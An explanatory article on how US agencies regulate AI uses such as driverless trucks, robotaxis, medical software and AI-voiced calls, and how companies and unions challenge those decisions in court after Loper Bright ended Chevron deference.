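# Companies' lawsuits against regulators over what AI systems may do, and AI rules after Chevron deference

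## How agencies come to control what AI systems may do

In the United States, government agencies decide much of what AI systems may do, mostly under statutes that Congress passed before modern AI existed. A company that objects to a decision can ask a court to cancel it. For example, federal rules require a driver who stops a truck on a highway shoulder to set out reflective triangles or flares, which a driverless truck cannot do. Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, and Waymo, the robotaxi company, asked the federal truck-safety agency for permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024, and within weeks Aurora sued, claiming that the refusal was arbitrary, according to Axios' *Autonomous trucking company sues over 1970s safety rules*.

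### From statute to rule

An agency is a government body that applies statutes, and it has only the powers that statutes give it. Much of its work is therefore interpreting statutes to find out how far its power reaches, as Open Casebook's law-school text *Judicial Review of Agency Decisions (APA Section 706)* explains. In the truck case, Congress gave the Department of Transportation power over commercial truck safety, and a branch of the department, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), exercises it.

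FMCSA controls what AI systems may do mainly through rules. A rule is a binding general requirement that an agency usually issues after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. The triangle rule dates from 1972, before Congress created FMCSA in 1999. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the official notice of the refusal, the driver has ten minutes to place the warning devices at fixed spots in front of the truck and behind it. The devices must be three reflective triangles, at least six fusees (a kind of flare), or three liquid-burning flares. A separate rule requires the truck's exterior lamps to burn steadily. A flashing beacon on the cab therefore satisfies neither rule, because it is not a listed device and it flashes.

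Regulators wrote none of these rules with AI in mind. The rule holds back driverless trucks because it was written for trucks with human drivers, and the federal design standards for cars were also written for human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those standards, told the magazine Reason that it plans to drop requirements that matter only to human drivers, including those for brake pedals, gear shifters and windscreen wipers (*The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race*, 2026).

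Other rules address AI directly. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026. A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it may apply to run a commercial service, and each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operation are safe. The rules also lifted California's ban on driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds and let the department restrict a company's fleet by size, place, speed or weather. One set of rules can thus both loosen and tighten the limits on AI, which is partly why companies and their opponents both end up in court.

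### Guidance, orders and exemptions

Guidance is an agency's published view of the law or of its own plans, and it does not itself bind the public. NHTSA is now rewriting its technical guidance for automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, on subjects such as remote assistance and what a vehicle should do after a crash. Guidance can still matter a great deal. The driverless trucking business depends on FMCSA's interpretation that its existing rules do not require a human driver. An agency can generally change such an interpretation without public comment, which may explain why the industry's supporters want something harder to change. A bill, the America Drives Act, would write the interpretation into statute, according to Gallagher in *Wall Street sees turning point for driverless trucks*.

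Orders, by contrast, are binding. An order is an agency's decision in a particular matter, and the agency can usually issue one much faster than a general rule. NHTSA has a standing order that requires manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency has since relaxed the deadlines and narrowed the types of crash covered, but the main duty to report remains, as the law firm Husch Blackwell noted in *Federal and California Regulators Advance Autonomous Vehicle Rules*. An order can also apply to a single company. In October 2023, California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Similarly, the Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it needs an export licence for a named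 product or transaction.

An exemption is permission not to follow a rule, normally for a limited time and on conditions. FMCSA may grant one only if it finds that the result would likely be at least as safe as following the rule. The applicant has to name the provisions it wants relief from, explain why, analyse the effect on safety and describe how it would make up for the missing protection. FMCSA then publishes the request, takes comments and publishes its decision with reasons. An exemption can run for five years and the agency may renew it, while a waiver gives relief for up to three months. In the dispute over flashing lights, Aurora dropped its suit when it received a waiver in October 2025. A year later, the agency gave qualifying driverless trucks a five-year exemption, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*.

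Exemptions for cars follow a different test, which shows a limit on the agencies' control. In July 2026 NHTSA excused Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, from parts of eight vehicle standards until July 2028. The legal question, according to the notice of the grant (NHTSA (2026)), was whether those standards, which cover features such as brakes, mirrors and glass, were keeping off the market a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied with them. The agency conceded that it has no performance requirements for driving software, and that in an exemption decision it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance", a passage that Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) picked out as the most interesting part of the ruling. But NHTSA also attached a condition under which it will authorise Zoox's operations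 in stages as the software matures, so it gained some control over the AI through the terms of a permission that Zoox had asked for. A company that needs no exemption would escape that supervision, and Tesla, which has not applied for one for its Cybercab, appears to be counting on this.

American carmakers such as Tesla certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before a sale. For most medical devices that carry more than a low risk, a company must wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve the product before selling it. A carmaker therefore sues over a rule that restricts it, while a maker of diagnostic software will sue over the FDA's refusal or delay.

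### Who controls what

The table gives the main bodies for the uses of AI that come up most often. It leaves out many overlaps.

| Use of AI | Who controls it | Main statute |
|---|---|---|
| Design of driverless cars and trucks | NHTSA | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 |
| Operation of driverless trucks in interstate commerce | FMCSA | Motor Carrier Safety Act, 1984 |
| Driverless vehicles on a state's roads | State motor vehicle departments; in California also the Public Utilities Commission, for paid rides | State law, such as California's 2012 statute on autonomous vehicles |
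| Medical software | FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938, with its device amendments of 1976 |
| AI voices in phone calls | Federal Communications Commission | Telephone Consumer Protection Act, 1991 |
| Exports of AI chips and models | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 |
| Deception of consumers | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general | Federal Trade Commission Act, 1914; state consumer law |
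| Decisions on hiring and jobs | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Civil Rights Act, 1964 |
| Decisions on credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; bank regulators | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, 1974 |

Companies may need both federal and state permission, since neither replaces the other. After receiving its federal exemption, Zoox still had to meet the requirements of regulators in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides, Smart Cities Dive reported. A driverless truck in California likewise needs a state permit and must comply with federal trucking rules.

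The newest federal statute in the table dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and most are decades older. Only the California statute addresses the technology it governs by name. Agencies have therefore applied older statutory language to new technology. The 1991 telephone statute restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission declared that this covers AI-generated voices. The FDA regulates diagnostic software under a definition of "device" that Congress wrote for hardware, although Congress excluded some kinds of health software from it in 2016. Such interpretations became easier to challenge in June 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended Chevron deference, the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

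Congress could write newer laws. At the oral argument in that litigation, Justice Elena Kagan doubted that it could do so with much foresight, saying that on AI Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Chevron Decision Will Impact Privacy and AI Regulations*).

The gap is widest for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level available. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute dedicated to their safety. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined what it would take to require government approval before a developer trains or releases such a model, as regulators do for aviation, drugs and nuclear power. They concluded that Congress would have to pass a new law, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect an agency to show clear authority before it claims a power of great economic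 or political importance. They also doubted that ordinary rulemaking could keep pace with AI.

The closest the federal government has come to a general rule on frontier models is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to make companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations report on their training runs and safety practices to the Commerce Department. The order did not require companies to get approval, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, a newsletter essay from July 2024, raised a concern about the order that still applies after its revocation. An official who receives such reports might ask a company by email to change a safety practice or postpone a release, and only the company would be in a position to sue. Even the company might not have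 a formal decision to challenge.

### The grounds for setting a decision aside

Where there is a formal decision by a federal agency, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs the challenge. Its section 706, whose text is in the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011), lists the grounds on which a court must set agency action aside. The main ones are these:

- The decision is arbitrary or capricious, which usually means that the agency ignored important evidence or failed to give a reasoned explanation.
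- It conflicts with a statute or some other law.
- It violates a constitutional right, such as freedom of speech or due process.
- It goes beyond the authority that the statute gives the agency.
- The agency skipped a procedure that the law requires, such as public notice and comment.
- Substantial evidence does not support it (a test mostly for decisions that follow a formal hearing).

Section 706 also lets a court compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. This matters to companies in a fast-moving field because a delayed decision can harm them as much as a refusal. FMCSA took almost two years to decide the request from Aurora and Waymo.

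Courts normally judge a decision on the record the agency had, so both sides use the comment period to build that record for a later suit. FMCSA received 51 comments on the flashing lights request. Twenty-five generally supported it, including comments from truck makers, trucking associations and a police organisation. Another 25 raised concerns, including comments from transport unions, safety groups and the association of owner-operator drivers, and one was neutral.

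### Three kinds of suit

A company that sues over a rule is challenging a requirement that applies to everyone in the field. It does not have to show that it deserves special treatment, and the argument tends to be about the legal questions of whether Congress gave the agency this power and whether the agency followed the right procedure.

In a suit like Aurora's, the company leaves the rule unchallenged and argues that the agency wrongly denied it an exemption. Because the statute normally leaves the judgment on safety to the agency, the dispute is over evidence and reasoning, and the company has the harder task of showing that no reasonable reading of the record supports the denial.

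Suits against bans and exclusions challenge orders aimed at a particular company or product, such as an order that takes a fleet off the road, bars government purchases of a model or blocks its export. The government often justifies these orders on national security grounds, and in those cases it may have evidence it does not want to disclose. The company is also likely to lose money from the first day, so it will usually want a court to step in before the case is over.

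Unions, cities and campaign groups can also sue regulators, using much the same legal process as companies, to narrow what AI systems may do. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid robotaxi service in San Francisco with no limit on area, hours or fleet size. The city asked the commission to pause the decision, citing incidents in which the cars had got in the way of emergency crews (San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023)), and later sued the commission.

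The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, have sued to have California's rules of April 2026 repealed. Their suit, announced in a press release (Teamsters 2026), is about procedure as much as safety. California agencies must study and disclose the economic impact of a major regulation. The union alleges that the motor vehicle department avoided this by assuming that driverless trucks would eliminate no jobs, which let it use a process for changes with an economic impact of less than $50 million in their first year. Lockridge (2026) reported in August that the department had begun approving tests of heavy driverless trucks while the suit was pending, and that Aurora was among the first companies to receive a permit.

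## Who can sue, when, where, and what a court can order

Before a federal court considers whether an agency broke the law, the challenger must show that the agency's decision is final and harms it, and that it sued on time and in the right court. A challenger that fails on any of these points loses without a ruling on whether the decision was lawful, so government lawyers usually raise them first.

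### Injury

The Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes, so the Supreme Court requires challengers to have standing. A challenger must show that the agency's decision has caused it concrete harm, or is about to, and that a court order could remedy that harm. Congress cannot remove this requirement by creating a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a class action against a credit bureau, the Court rejected most class members' claims for lack of concrete harm, according to a law text from Carolina Academic Press.

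A company has little trouble showing that it has standing to challenge a rule that restricts its own product. Businesses that a rule affects only indirectly can sometimes sue too. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), as summarised by OpenJurist, the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge federal approval of California rules that bound only carmakers, because the rules required more electric cars and so reduced petrol sales. On similar reasoning, a chip maker might be able to challenge a limit on training AI models if it could show that the limit would reduce its chip sales.

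Also in 2025, in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor*, the Court held that shops hoping to sell a vaping product may challenge the FDA's refusal to authorise it, although only the manufacturer had applied. The tobacco statute lets any person "adversely affected" by a refusal challenge it in court, and Congress used the same words for several kinds of FDA decisions on medical devices. A distributor of diagnostic software might therefore try to bring a similar challenge.

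People who want stricter regulation often find standing harder to show. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who objected to the FDA's looser conditions on the abortion drug mifepristone lacked standing, because they did not prescribe the drug and could not show that the FDA had injured them. A campaign group that fears a frontier model faces much the same obstacle unless one of its members can point to a specific harm.

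### A final decision

The APA generally allows review only of final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), this means a decision that completes the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. A proposed rule is not final, because the agency may still change it. In 2024, for instance, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to define AI-generated calls and require more transparency about them, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*. A telemarketer who dislikes such a proposal can submit comments but cannot sue until the FCC adopts a rule.

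Guidance and warnings usually have no legal consequences of their own. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, held in 2012 that FDA warning letters are not final agency action. A maker of diagnostic software that receives one may therefore lose customers and still be unable to challenge the letter in court.

### The deadline

Unless a more specific statute applies, a challenger has six years to sue the federal government. Most appeals courts used to count the six years from the day the agency issued the rule, so challengers could no longer attack a rule directly once it was more than six years old.

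The Supreme Court changed this in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024), holding that each challenger's six years to sue under the APA start with its own injury. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, objected to a 2011 Federal Reserve rule that let banks charge shops up to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the value for each debit-card payment. It joined a suit in 2021, but the lower courts dismissed its claim because, by their count, the six years had run out before the business existed. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The statute allows six years after "the right of action first accrues", and the majority reasoned that a right accrues only when its holder can use it, which under the APA requires an injury.

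Suppose that in June 2026 a federal agency, acting under a statute that sets no special deadline for lawsuits, issues a final rule requiring an outside audit before anyone sells a certain kind of AI system. A developer already selling such systems has until June 2032 to sue. A startup founded in March 2030 that first has to pay for an audit in January 2031 has six years from then, until January 2037, which is more than ten years after the rule. The founding date matters only because the rule could not have cost the startup anything before it existed.

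Older companies can also benefit, because an industry that has missed its deadline to sue can look for a newcomer to add as a plaintiff. Two trade associations began the *Corner Post* case, and they added the truck stop after the government objected that their own claims were late.

Dissenting in *Corner Post*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned of a "tsunami of lawsuits against agencies". In *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024), the law firm Crowell & Moring thought the decision might have a larger immediate effect than *Loper Bright*, but noted that new challengers still have to win on the law and that earlier judgments upholding a rule will at least remain persuasive. Corner Post won in August 2025, when a district judge cancelled the fee rule fourteen years after the Federal Reserve issued it, though the judge suspended the order during the appeal.

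The majority distinguished statutes whose deadlines run from the date the agency acts, so the decision does not help against rules they cover. Many rules on driverless vehicles fall under such statutes. The deadline is 60 days for an FMCSA rule and 59 days for a NHTSA vehicle standard. If the 2026 rule in the example came from FMCSA, the deadline for a direct challenge would pass more than three years before the startup existed.

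### The right court

A suit under the APA normally starts in a federal district court, the ordinary trial court. The challenger can usually choose between Washington, where most agencies have their headquarters, and its home district. Judges differ in how sceptical they are of agencies, so a company based in Texas may well prefer to sue there.

Congress has required challenges to some agencies' decisions to start in the appeals courts. The Administrative Orders Review Act of 1950, usually known as the Hobbs Act, covers many decisions of the FCC, the Department of Transportation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several other agencies. A challenger must file a petition in an appeals court within 60 days, which is why Aurora's case over warning lights began there. A trial would add little, since the judges review a record that the agency has already compiled. An early decision by one court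 also avoids the delay and uncertainty of many separate suits, as the Supreme Court explained in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025). If challengers file in several appeals courts soon after the agency's decision, a lottery picks the one that will hear all the petitions.

Challengers still have some choice of court, because they can normally petition either in Washington or where they have their main office. R.J. Reynolds Vapor, a North Carolina company, filed together with a Texas retailer in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The progressive advocacy group Alliance for Justice objected that the Supreme Court's ruling would help tobacco companies steer their cases to that court, where the group thinks they are more likely to win. An AI company might use a local reseller in the same way, although the Supreme Court did not decide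 whether a manufacturer may rely on a retailer's location.

### Contesting a rule in self-defence

A company that has missed every deadline may still argue that the agency misread the law, once someone uses the agency's reading against the company. *McLaughlin* established this for agencies under the Hobbs Act. McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unsolicited fax advertisements, on behalf of a class that included people who received them through online services. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act did not cover online fax services. The Hobbs Act gives the appeals courts exclusive power to "determine the validity" of FCC orders, so the trial judge followed the ruling, which reduced the claim to 12 faxes and $6,000.

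The Supreme Court reversed, again by six votes to three. The majority held that the trial judge must read the statute independently, while giving the FCC's view "appropriate respect". It reasoned that a judge "determine[s] the validity" of an order by issuing a formal declaration about it, not by merely deciding whether a defendant is liable. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that a judge who finds the FCC's reading legally wrong has plainly determined that the order is invalid.

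The majority also thought it unfair to expect every business to sue within 60 days, including businesses that did not yet exist. The startup in the example did not exist in time to petition against FMCSA's rule, but if the government later took it to court for breaking the rule, it could argue that the statute never allowed the rule. However, Congress expressly ruled out late challenges in the Clean Air Act and a few other statutes, and a company that has already lost a direct challenge may be unable to raise the same point again.

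*McLaughlin* makes the FCC's February 2024 ruling on AI voices less secure. The ruling applies the same Act's limits on "artificial" voices to AI-generated ones, so telemarketers who use them need the recipient's prior written consent, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

The 60-day period for petitioning against the ruling ended in April 2024. But a company sued by a consumer over AI calls can now ask the judge to interpret "artificial" afresh. If the judge finds the calls unlawful, the Act sets minimum damages of $500 per call, or $50 million for 100,000 calls, and the court can triple the damages if the violation was deliberate.

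The FCC's main reading looks strong even without deference, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. Its view that the restrictions also apply when a live agent on the call controls the generated voice may be easier to attack. A company whose staff speak through accent-changing software could argue that the recipient is hearing a person.

Trial judges have already used this freedom on a related question. The FCC has long treated text messages as calls, but in 2025 federal judges in Illinois and Florida held that the Act's do-not-call provision does not cover texts, while a judge in Oregon held that it does.

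A win for a defendant would not cancel the FCC's ruling. In an earlier case on the same question, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that when a court reads the statute differently, the agency's order "stands today as well as it did yesterday", a line quoted in the Harvard Law Review's comment on *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025). The FCC could go on applying its reading and other judges could agree with it, so a company that calls people nationwide would have to plan for both readings. Companies can also lose from this, as McKesson did when the Supreme Court took away the certainty that came with an FCC reading in its favor.

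### What a court can order

A challenger that wins does not always get rid of the decision. The table compares the main orders a federal court can make.

| Order | What it does | When | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacatur | Cancels the rule or decision | End of the case | Normally everyone whom the rule affects |
| Return to the agency without vacatur | Requires the agency to correct its mistake, with the rule still in force | End of the case | Often nobody at first |
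| Stay | Suspends the rule or decision while the case continues | Early | Often everyone whom the rule affects |
| Injunction | Orders officials to do something or to stop | Early or at the end | The plaintiffs |

Courts usually vacate a rule they find unlawful, and sometimes vacatur is the only order that would help the challenger. Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained in a separate opinion that Corner Post would have gained nothing from an order that stopped the government from enforcing the Federal Reserve's fee rule against it, because the rule bound banks, not shops. Vacatur does less for a company that wants permission, because an agency whose refusal of an exemption is vacated has to decide again and may refuse again with better reasons.

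When deciding whether to leave a defective rule in force, the D.C. Circuit and other courts consider how serious the agency's mistake is and how much disruption vacating the rule would cause. For example, if an agency failed to answer an important comment on its testing rule for robotaxis, a court might leave the rule in place while the agency answered. The company that won the case would still have to run the tests in the meantime.

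To get a stay, a challenger normally has to show that it will probably win and that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court also considers the harm to others and the public interest. Lost money does not usually count as irreparable, because a court can award it later. But because the APA does not allow damages against federal agencies, some appeals courts, notably the Fifth Circuit, accept the cost of complying with a rule as irreparable harm. Where a company sues can therefore determine whether it has to comply for a year or more while it waits for judgment.

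District judges had sometimes issued universal injunctions, which stopped the government from applying a policy to anyone. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Trump v. CASA*, a case about President Trump's order on birthright citizenship, that federal courts probably lack this power. An injunction may go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If one AI developer wins an injunction against a government policy, competitors that want the same protection have to bring their own suits, join a class action or belong to an association that sues for its members.

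The Court left open whether the APA lets judges vacate a rule for everyone, so companies that want an industry-wide result have good reason to challenge an agency's rule under the APA. A presidential order is harder to challenge because the President is not an agency under the APA, and companies may have to wait until an agency acts on the order.

### When the agency gives way

A federal court can decide only a live dispute. If the agency withdraws its rule after a company sues, or grants the company the permission it sought, the court usually has nothing left to order and dismisses the case as moot. Companies also drop such cases themselves, as Aurora did when it received its waiver.

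An agency that expects to lose may benefit from giving the company what it wants before the court rules. The company often gets this sooner than a judgment would have come. The agency avoids a judgment that other companies could cite, and it can defend the same reading of the statute against the next challenger.

An agency that voluntarily stops the conduct being challenged can end the lawsuit only by showing that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man continue his suit after the government had taken him off the No Fly List. The government had promised not to relist him based on what it then knew, but the Court found that this did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again. Formally repealing a rule is more convincing than such a promise. A court may also hear a dispute that has ended if such disputes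 are too short for review and the same company will probably face another. A suspension of a robotaxi fleet for a few weeks might qualify.

### The Teamsters' suit against California

Opponents of AI systems have to meet similar conditions, though state courts apply their own versions. Teamsters California sued over the state's rules for driverless trucks on August 5, 2026, in Alameda County Superior Court. California law lets any interested person ask a superior court to rule on whether a regulation is valid, so the union does not have to meet the federal test of injury. That probably helps it, because the harm it fears is some way off, as the first permits require a safety driver behind the wheel. The union warns in its complaint that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 drivers in the state, while *The California Teamsters union is suing the state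 over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives a union figure of around 400,000.

The union meets the other conditions with little trouble. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the rules in April, so its decision was final, and the union sued within about three months.

The main claim, that the DMV wrongly avoided a full economic study, depends on whether the rules pass the $50 million threshold. The DMV put the cost at $5.8 million, while the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million and a total of almost $576 million, according to Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. Much of the gap arises because the union counts what trucking companies would spend on trucks, buildings, test drivers and technicians to enter the California market, which it alleges the DMV left out. If the court agrees that such spending counts, the study would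 be required even if direct costs were only a little over a sixth of the union's estimate.

The union has a useful precedent in *Western States Petroleum Association v. Board of Equalization* (2013), in which the California Supreme Court struck down a tax regulation because the agency had not properly assessed its economic impact. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), published by the free-market R Street Institute, criticizes the suit but concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit. It argues that full repeal would go too far and that the union is not asking for the missing assessment. But Riquelmy reports that the union wants the court to set the rules aside, bar the DMV from enforcing them, and declare them a major regulation, which would require the state to carry out the assessment.

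Filing the suit did not suspend the rules. Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, received a test permit within days, as Aurora did. Kodiak soon had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its Mountain View office, according to The Next Web's *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*. The permits generally bar testing on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. News coverage through the end of August reports no ruling on the union's claims.

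The union is also pursuing the matter through politics. State lawmakers passed a bill in 2023 to require human operators in autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, which left the DMV to set the terms. During the 2026 campaign for governor, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the DMV's rules for heavy vehicles if he won. If the governor who takes office in January 2027 repeals them, the Teamsters' case would probably become moot, and Aurora and Kodiak would instead have an injury and a final decision to challenge.

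## What courts ask about an agency's authority since 2024

A company can argue that Congress never gave the agency the power it used, provided the company has standing, is challenging a final decision and has sued in the right court. Since *Loper Bright*, federal judges must decide for themselves what the statute means, so the outcome depends heavily on its wording.

### The two *Chevron* steps

The earlier practice came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Congress had required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could alter one piece of equipment without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. An environmental group argued that each piece of equipment was a source. The Supreme Court upheld the EPA, and courts soon applied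 its reasoning as a general test:

1. The judge used the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge applied the statute and the agency's view made no difference.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous on the question, the judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

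Deference did not always favor the same political side. In *Chevron* it protected a rule that industry liked, and AI companies may be worse off without it when an agency relaxes a limit and a campaign group sues.

Under the Chevron test, courts presumed that when Congress left a statute ambiguous, it wanted the agency that administers the statute to resolve the ambiguity. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) summarises the reasons for this presumption, which were that agencies know more about the subject than judges do and that they answer to an elected president. Over time the Supreme Court narrowed the test. It generally applied only when the agency had used a formal process such as notice and comment, and it did not apply to questions of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court last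 deferred to an agency under the test in 2016. Lower courts kept doing so until the Court overruled Chevron in 2024, so the Congressional Research Service expects the change to matter most there.

### What *Loper Bright* decided

The case that ended *Chevron* deference was about herring boats. A federal fisheries statute lets the government require boats to carry observers who collect data. In 2020 the fisheries agency made the owners of some herring boats pay for the observers, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute did not settle whether the agency could do that, but the federal appeals court in Washington found the agency's reading reasonable and upheld the rule under *Chevron*.

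In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices of the Supreme Court that Chevron deference conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Section 706 of the APA requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". It sets a deferential standard for reviewing an agency's findings of fact and policy choices, but not for questions of law. In the majority's view, even an unclear statute has one best meaning, and a court has to find it. Roberts wrote of an agency's reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the herring boats had to pay for onboard observers.

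The majority relied only on the APA, as The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) points out, although the fishing companies had also made a constitutional argument. Congress could therefore presumably restore deference by amending the APA or by calling for it in a particular statute. Some lawyers doubt the Court would allow this. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, in *After Chevron*, think the opinion hints at a constitutional rule that Congress cannot change, and Justice Clarence Thomas argued for such a rule in a separate opinion.

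### The questions in order

The Court did not put a new numbered test in place of the old one. In practice, a judge who has to decide whether a federal agency had the power it used can work through these questions:

1. Has a binding decision, perhaps one from the *Chevron* years, already settled the point?
2. Do the words of the statute clearly answer the question?
3. Did Congress leave the choice to the agency?
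4. If not, what is the best reading, and does the agency's view help to show it?

**Earlier decisions.** The *Loper Bright* majority wrote that its decision does not reopen earlier cases that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. Overruling one of those cases requires a special justification, and the earlier court's deference to the agency is not enough. In *Tennessee v. Becerra* (2024), for example, a federal appeals court followed a 1991 Supreme Court decision that had applied *Chevron* to the same family-planning statute.

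This protection does not cover the many agency readings that nobody challenged, and Justice Kagan predicted in her dissent that judges who want to overrule an old decision will find some justification for it. A decision by one appeals court also does not bind another. In 2016 the appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC's "net neutrality" rules for internet providers under *Chevron*. The agency later repealed them and then adopted similar rules in 2024, and a different appeals court struck those down in January 2025. Agencies that regulate AI will rarely get much help from old decisions, because few courts ruled on AI before 2024.

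When a statute's text is clear, courts reach the same result they would have reached at the first step of *Chevron*. An old statute can clearly cover a new product. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that a 1968 gun statute covers at least some kits of parts that a buyer can quickly assemble into a working gun, and it upheld the agency's rule without deference. Similar reasoning supports the FCC's ruling on AI voices.

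*Chevron's Legacy* (2025), an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, predicts that judges will still disagree about whether a statute is clear and which reading of it is best, and that they will strike down agency actions that conflict with the reading they prefer. Under *Chevron*, two judges who disagreed about the best reading could both uphold the agency, but now at least one of them has to rule against it.

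### Delegated discretion

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency. The judge must then respect the agency's choice within the limits Congress set. The table shows some of the majority's examples of wording that has this effect.

| Wording | Where Congress used it | What the agency may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Terms "defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary" | Exemption from wage law for people who provide companionship to the old or infirm | What the terms mean |
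| "as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate" | Duty to report nuclear defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" | Which hazards count |
| "in the judgment of" the EPA's Administrator | Limits on water pollution | Whether discharges would interfere with water quality |
| "appropriate and necessary" | Air pollution from power plants | Whether to regulate |

The majority also mentioned statutes that let an agency "fill up the details" of a scheme, and statutes that use flexible words such as "reasonable". An AI statute that required developers to report any "serious incident, as defined by the Secretary" would expressly delegate the definition to the agency. If the statute required them to report "serious incidents" without that phrase, a court might decide for itself which incidents are serious.

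Flexible wording in a statute still limits what an agency can do. Congress told the EPA to regulate power plants under one programme if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the EPA decided it could make that finding without considering cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that it could not. After *Loper Bright*, a judge similarly has to determine the boundaries of an agency's discretion and then check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

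Federal truck safety statutes require the Department of Transportation to set minimum standards so that trucks are equipped and operated safely, and they give it a good deal of discretion in doing so. A company that argued that Congress had never authorised a rule on warning triangles would probably lose, which helps to explain why Aurora did not challenge the rule itself.

General clauses that let an agency make the rules it needs to carry out a statute are harder to classify. Agencies argue that such clauses let them fill gaps, while their opponents say the power to write rules does not include the power to decide what Congress's words mean. The wording in the table is much safer for an agency because it ties the discretion to a particular term or decision.

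Dewey and Jenks (2024) wrote in *Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Doctrine, Expands Power of Judiciary* that it was unclear how lower courts would apply this part of the opinion. The Congressional Research Service noted that courts may find delegations more readily now that ambiguity alone no longer helps an agency, which would limit how many cases agencies lose. A judge inclined to trust the agency could therefore reach much the same result as before, but would have to point to words in the statute that support it.

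*Loper Bright* protects only delegations that the Constitution allows. Some justices would like to limit how much power Congress can delegate, but so far the majority has not agreed. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined to revive the largely dormant doctrine against excessive delegation (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

### The best reading and *Skidmore* respect

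If Congress left no choice to the agency, the judge looks for the best reading with the usual tools, such as the statute's ordinary meaning, structure and history. The agency's view can still count as evidence. This idea comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which employees of a meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on the premises in case of a fire alarm. The Supreme Court held that waiting time could count as work, and found the published views of the official who administered the wage statute useful but not binding.

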